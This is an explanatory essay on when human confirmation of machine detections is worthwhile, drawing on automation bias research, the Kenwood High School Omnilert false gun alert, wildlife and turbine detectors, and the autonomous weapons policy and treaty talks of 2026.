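Suppose 20% of detections are wrong, and the person confirming them rejects three-quarters of those but also loses 5% of the right ones. For every 100 detections, confirmation then prevents 15 wrong actions and causes 4 missed targets. Leaving out the person's wages, confirmation is worthwhile unless a missed target is more than 3.75 times as bad as a wrong action.

### Rare errors and reversible ones

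Some machines rarely act wrongly. The lidar models of the Felixer cat trap averaged one wrong firing every 429 trap nights in the New South Wales desert, and it would be hard to justify keeping a ranger awake to prevent such errors. Other machines make errors that are easy to undo. IdentiFlight often stops a wind turbine for a raven, but the turbine loses only a few minutes of electricity.

The second objection holds when the action is reversible. The first should be applied with care, because an error rate measured in one place may not hold in another. For example, lidar Felixers in Tasmania classed 23% of passing Tasmanian devils as targets.

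A machine can also misjudge very few of the images it examines and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to search camera footage for guns. A lawyer suing over the system claims that it produces 12 false positives a day in the county, according to WMAR's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. With about 9,500 cameras, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Yet The Baltimore Banner reports that a state investigation found that fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. If the software called the police itself after every alert, more than 99% of the calls would be unnecessary.

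### Looking at the same dark image

A person can't recover detail that darkness or fog has removed from an image. A reviewer who sees only the frame that misled the detector will often make the same mistake.

Reviewers judge targets more accurately when they have information the detector lacked, such as a few seconds of video, a reading from a second sensor or a call to someone on site. They can also say that they can't tell. If the machine controls a trap or a weapon, an unsure answer should stop it from acting, so a reviewer can prevent harm without recognising the object any better than the detector does.

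Another objection is that the machine is more accurate than the person checking it. In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that autonomous functions could make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims higher hit rates for its target-lock module, but that module only steers, so those rates don't measure recognition. Comparisons of machine and human recognition are scarce. In Wyoming, IdentiFlight missed far fewer eagles than human observers, but it also mistook far more other birds for eagles.

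A person can usefully check a machine that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 of 100 detections, and a person would misjudge 20% of the same images, independently of the machine's errors. The person would then reject 8 of the 10 wrong detections and 18 of the 90 right ones. Requiring confirmation is then better if a wrong action is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target. The decision therefore depends on whether the person and the machine make different mistakes and which kind of mistake does more harm, not just on which of them is more accurate.

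### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a usually reliable machine's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, and to overlook what the machine fails to report.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

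| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced of these trained readers, who had a clear image and were not rushed, got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both forms of the bias. Eighty students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

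In a 2024 study closer to the military case, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew very little about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

This bias towards trusting the machine has killed people. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system, which uses radar rather than cameras, had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

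A check can also become a formality when there are too many targets. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked for attack. According to Hindustan Times, the Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing sources.

One way to reduce the bias is to have the reviewer name the object in the picture before seeing the machine's label and score, which makes it harder just to agree. Even a badly biased reviewer may be worth having. If the person in the opening example rejected only one in five of the wrong detections, confirmation would still prevent as much harm as it caused, assuming a missed target is exactly as bad as a wrong action.

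The larger danger is that designers take more risks because someone is supposed to be checking. Uber designed its test car not to brake hard in some emergencies because an operator sat behind the wheel. If a designer expects a reviewer to catch 75% of the errors and the reviewer catches only 20%, the machine is much more dangerous than the designer planned.

### Seconds to decide

Companies that sell gun detection advertise human checks that take only seconds in the best case. ZeroEyes (2026) claims that its reviewers alert the police as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds after a detection, and Omnilert claims that its staff can verify a weapon in as little as 3 seconds.

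Even a three-second human check is too long for a car. In a car travelling at 16 metres per second, SMIRK, the simulated braking system, would first examine a standing pedestrian from 64 metres away. The car would cover 48 metres during the check, leaving 16 metres, which is just enough to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. With a four-second check, the car would hit the pedestrian before it began to brake. The only remedies are better detection, lower speeds or accepting some needless braking.

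The Felixer has even less time. One cat survived because a software fault delayed the spray by 60 milliseconds. A cage trap could instead close at once and hold the animal until a ranger had looked at a photograph. Many machines can similarly do the reversible part of an action immediately and wait for a person to confirm the irreversible part. Emergency braking can't be divided this way, because the harmless part and the useful part are the same.

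A ship's defence against an incoming missile may have only seconds to act, so navies let such systems fire under supervision. A drone may have several minutes but lose its radio link to jamming. In Ukraine, the operator usually marks the target before the link fails, and the software then only steers. Outlook India describes a similar division of work in Ukraine's new interceptor drones, where the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage. An operator can therefore still confirm a target despite some jamming, but not if the jamming is so heavy that the operator never sees the target. Confirmation also can't account for changes after the command, such as a bus pulling up beside the target.

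Reviewers also reject real targets, particularly when such targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures held one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In a similar experiment two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, apparently because many had been slips by people used to pressing "no". A school official who cancels a dozen false gun alerts a day is in much the same position, so a button to reopen a cancelled alert might be a simple precaution.

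### Targets the person never sees

A person can confirm only what the machine reports, so if a detector misses someone in the dark, the reviewer has nothing to check. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* mentions that Omnilert's system did not detect the hidden gun carried into Antioch High School in Nashville before a fatal shooting in January 2025, so having more reviewers would not have helped.

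Human confirmation can correct false alarms and misclassifications, but not missed targets. An unsupervised machine would miss the same targets, so this limit isn't a reason to remove confirmation. However, the flight simulation with students shows that an aid can make people worse at noticing missed targets themselves.

Human confirmation can reduce misses, because designers can lower the detection threshold if a person will filter out the false alarms. Omnilert, for example, told WMAR that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review, since missing a real gun is the worst outcome. But no reviewer could keep up with the dozens of false alarms per image that Taylor and colleagues got at night when they limited misses to 20%.

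### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos was waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, with a confidence score of 90%, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

Two groups of people then reviewed the alert. As Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains, Omnilert's own staff check alerts before schools receive them. They passed this one because the image "closely resembled a gun being held", as a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner, adding that it still looks like one to most people. The district's reviewers, who also received a short video, rejected it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the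 times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him. The lawsuit says they also handcuffed and searched three of his friends, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says officers detained all four and searched one.

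Under the district's rules, the police should come only after a reviewer validates an alert. But the unconfirmed alert went to 15 people at once, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to the state's inspector general for education, the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, which can make a later message easy to miss. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

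The reviewers answered quickly and correctly, but anyone with the unconfirmed picture could start a police response without waiting for their answer. Confirmation protects people only if the action waits for it, so that nothing happens when reviewers don't answer or their message is lost or unread.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The office also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its alerts only to its security team. Such rules can't prevent every mistaken call to the police, because a principal who believes she sees a gun must be free to call them.

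Omnilert sent the district's staff thousands of alerts from 2023 on, and over 99% led to no call to the police after staff reviewed them. The lawsuit treats all of those as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, but some could have been toy guns or other cases that staff handled themselves. The published figures don't show whether reviewers ever cancelled an alert for a real gun. Human review also doesn't prevent every needless police response. On 7 November 2025 police searched nearby Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

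The four students sued on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* explains. No court has ruled on their claims. The company Omnilert has apologised for what the students went through and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

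### One detector, three machines

Suppose the same detector controls a wind turbine, a poison trap and a weapon, and only the harms differ between the three cases. The numbers here are invented. In each case, 80 of every 100 detections are right, and a reviewer rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 4 of the right ones.

| Machine | Harm of one wrong action | Harm of one missed target | Harm the reviewer prevents | Harm the reviewer adds |
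|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | 1 (needless stop) | 100 (eagle at risk) | 15 | 400 |
| Trap | 99 (native animal dies) | 1 (cat escapes) | 1,485 | 4 |
| Weapon | 1 (civilian vehicle hit) | 1 (military vehicle escapes) | 15 | 4 |

The turbine should stop for an eagle without waiting for a person to confirm the detection. One detection in five is wrong, but a wrong stop does too little harm to need preventing. Waiting is also risky, because an eagle gliding at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres during a 30-second review. A person is useful afterwards, to restart the blades.

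The first two premises clearly hold for the trap, but the delay is a problem. If a spraying trap has to wait for a ranger to confirm, every cat escapes and the trap never fires. Without a reviewer, it kills 20 native animals for every 80 cats, which at these values is far worse than switching it off. The owner therefore needs either a cage that holds the animal until a ranger can check it or a much better detector.

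The weapon row gives an escaped military vehicle the same weight as a civilian vehicle hit by mistake. This weighting favors letting the machine act alone, yet confirmation still gives the better result. Jamming can change that. If half the drones lose contact before anyone can answer, and those drones don't strike, confirmation prevents 17.5 wrong strikes but also 42 right ones. It is then worthwhile only if an escaped target counts for less than about 0.42 of a wrong strike. A commander who thinks escaped vehicles will kill many people will object to confirmation, while someone thinking of the families in the civilian vehicles will insist on it. More test data would narrow this disagreement but not end it.

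The sums also leave out the law, which requires armies to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones and take feasible precautions, whatever the totals. Armies therefore can't simply trade one kind of vehicle against the other. If asking a person to confirm is feasible, the duty to take precautions is an argument for asking.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. US military Directive 3000.09 defines the term in nearly the same words. By either definition, a drone that needs a person's approval for each target is not an autonomous weapon, even if that person just presses a button without studying the image.

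The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. A commander could exercise that judgement when launching the weapon, so the directive doesn't require a human to confirm before the machine acts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new version appears to be public. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a limited update and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

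US targeting doctrine has moved away from human confirmation, at least on paper. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then supervise actions rather than confirm them. The revision also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which can be true alongside the revision because the official was describing current systems.

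The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, with restrictions on the rest. Its objection to weapons that target people doesn't depend on their error rates. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls their use a "moral red line" and says better technology can't resolve the problem. She adds that a machine, unlike a commander, can't answer for an unlawful strike.

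The moral objection is a reason to have a person decide even if the machine never made a mistake. People who reject it will ask whether fewer civilians die when a person confirms or when the machine acts alone. The strongest reply to the ICRC is that if a machine ever did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would mean more deaths. No published measurement yet indicates that a weapon that chooses its own targets would kill fewer, so the reply is hypothetical for now.

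### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and sets out what limits should apply to them. They left open whether the limits would be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The text was still unpublished in October. A draft from May 2025 called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which could mean approving every target or only approving the launch. If the agreed text keeps that wording, it will remain unclear whether a person must confirm each strike.

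The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. LB.ua reports that over 100 states wanted a treaty and that Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol. China says that weapons must remain under human control and has backed negotiations. India opposes a blanket ban and prefers rules on how armies use autonomous weapons.

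At the UN talks on "killer robots", Russia began by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

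Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. Both responses are fair. The states gained a mandate to write rules, but the countries that blocked a treaty in November can block it again in 2028.

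A treaty would also be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for approval can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that doesn't, and differ only in its software. Hindustan Times notes that the evidence would probably have to come from wreckage after a strike, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone's computer happened to be unencrypted. A log of who approved which target, and when, would be better evidence, but the army that launched the drone would hold it.
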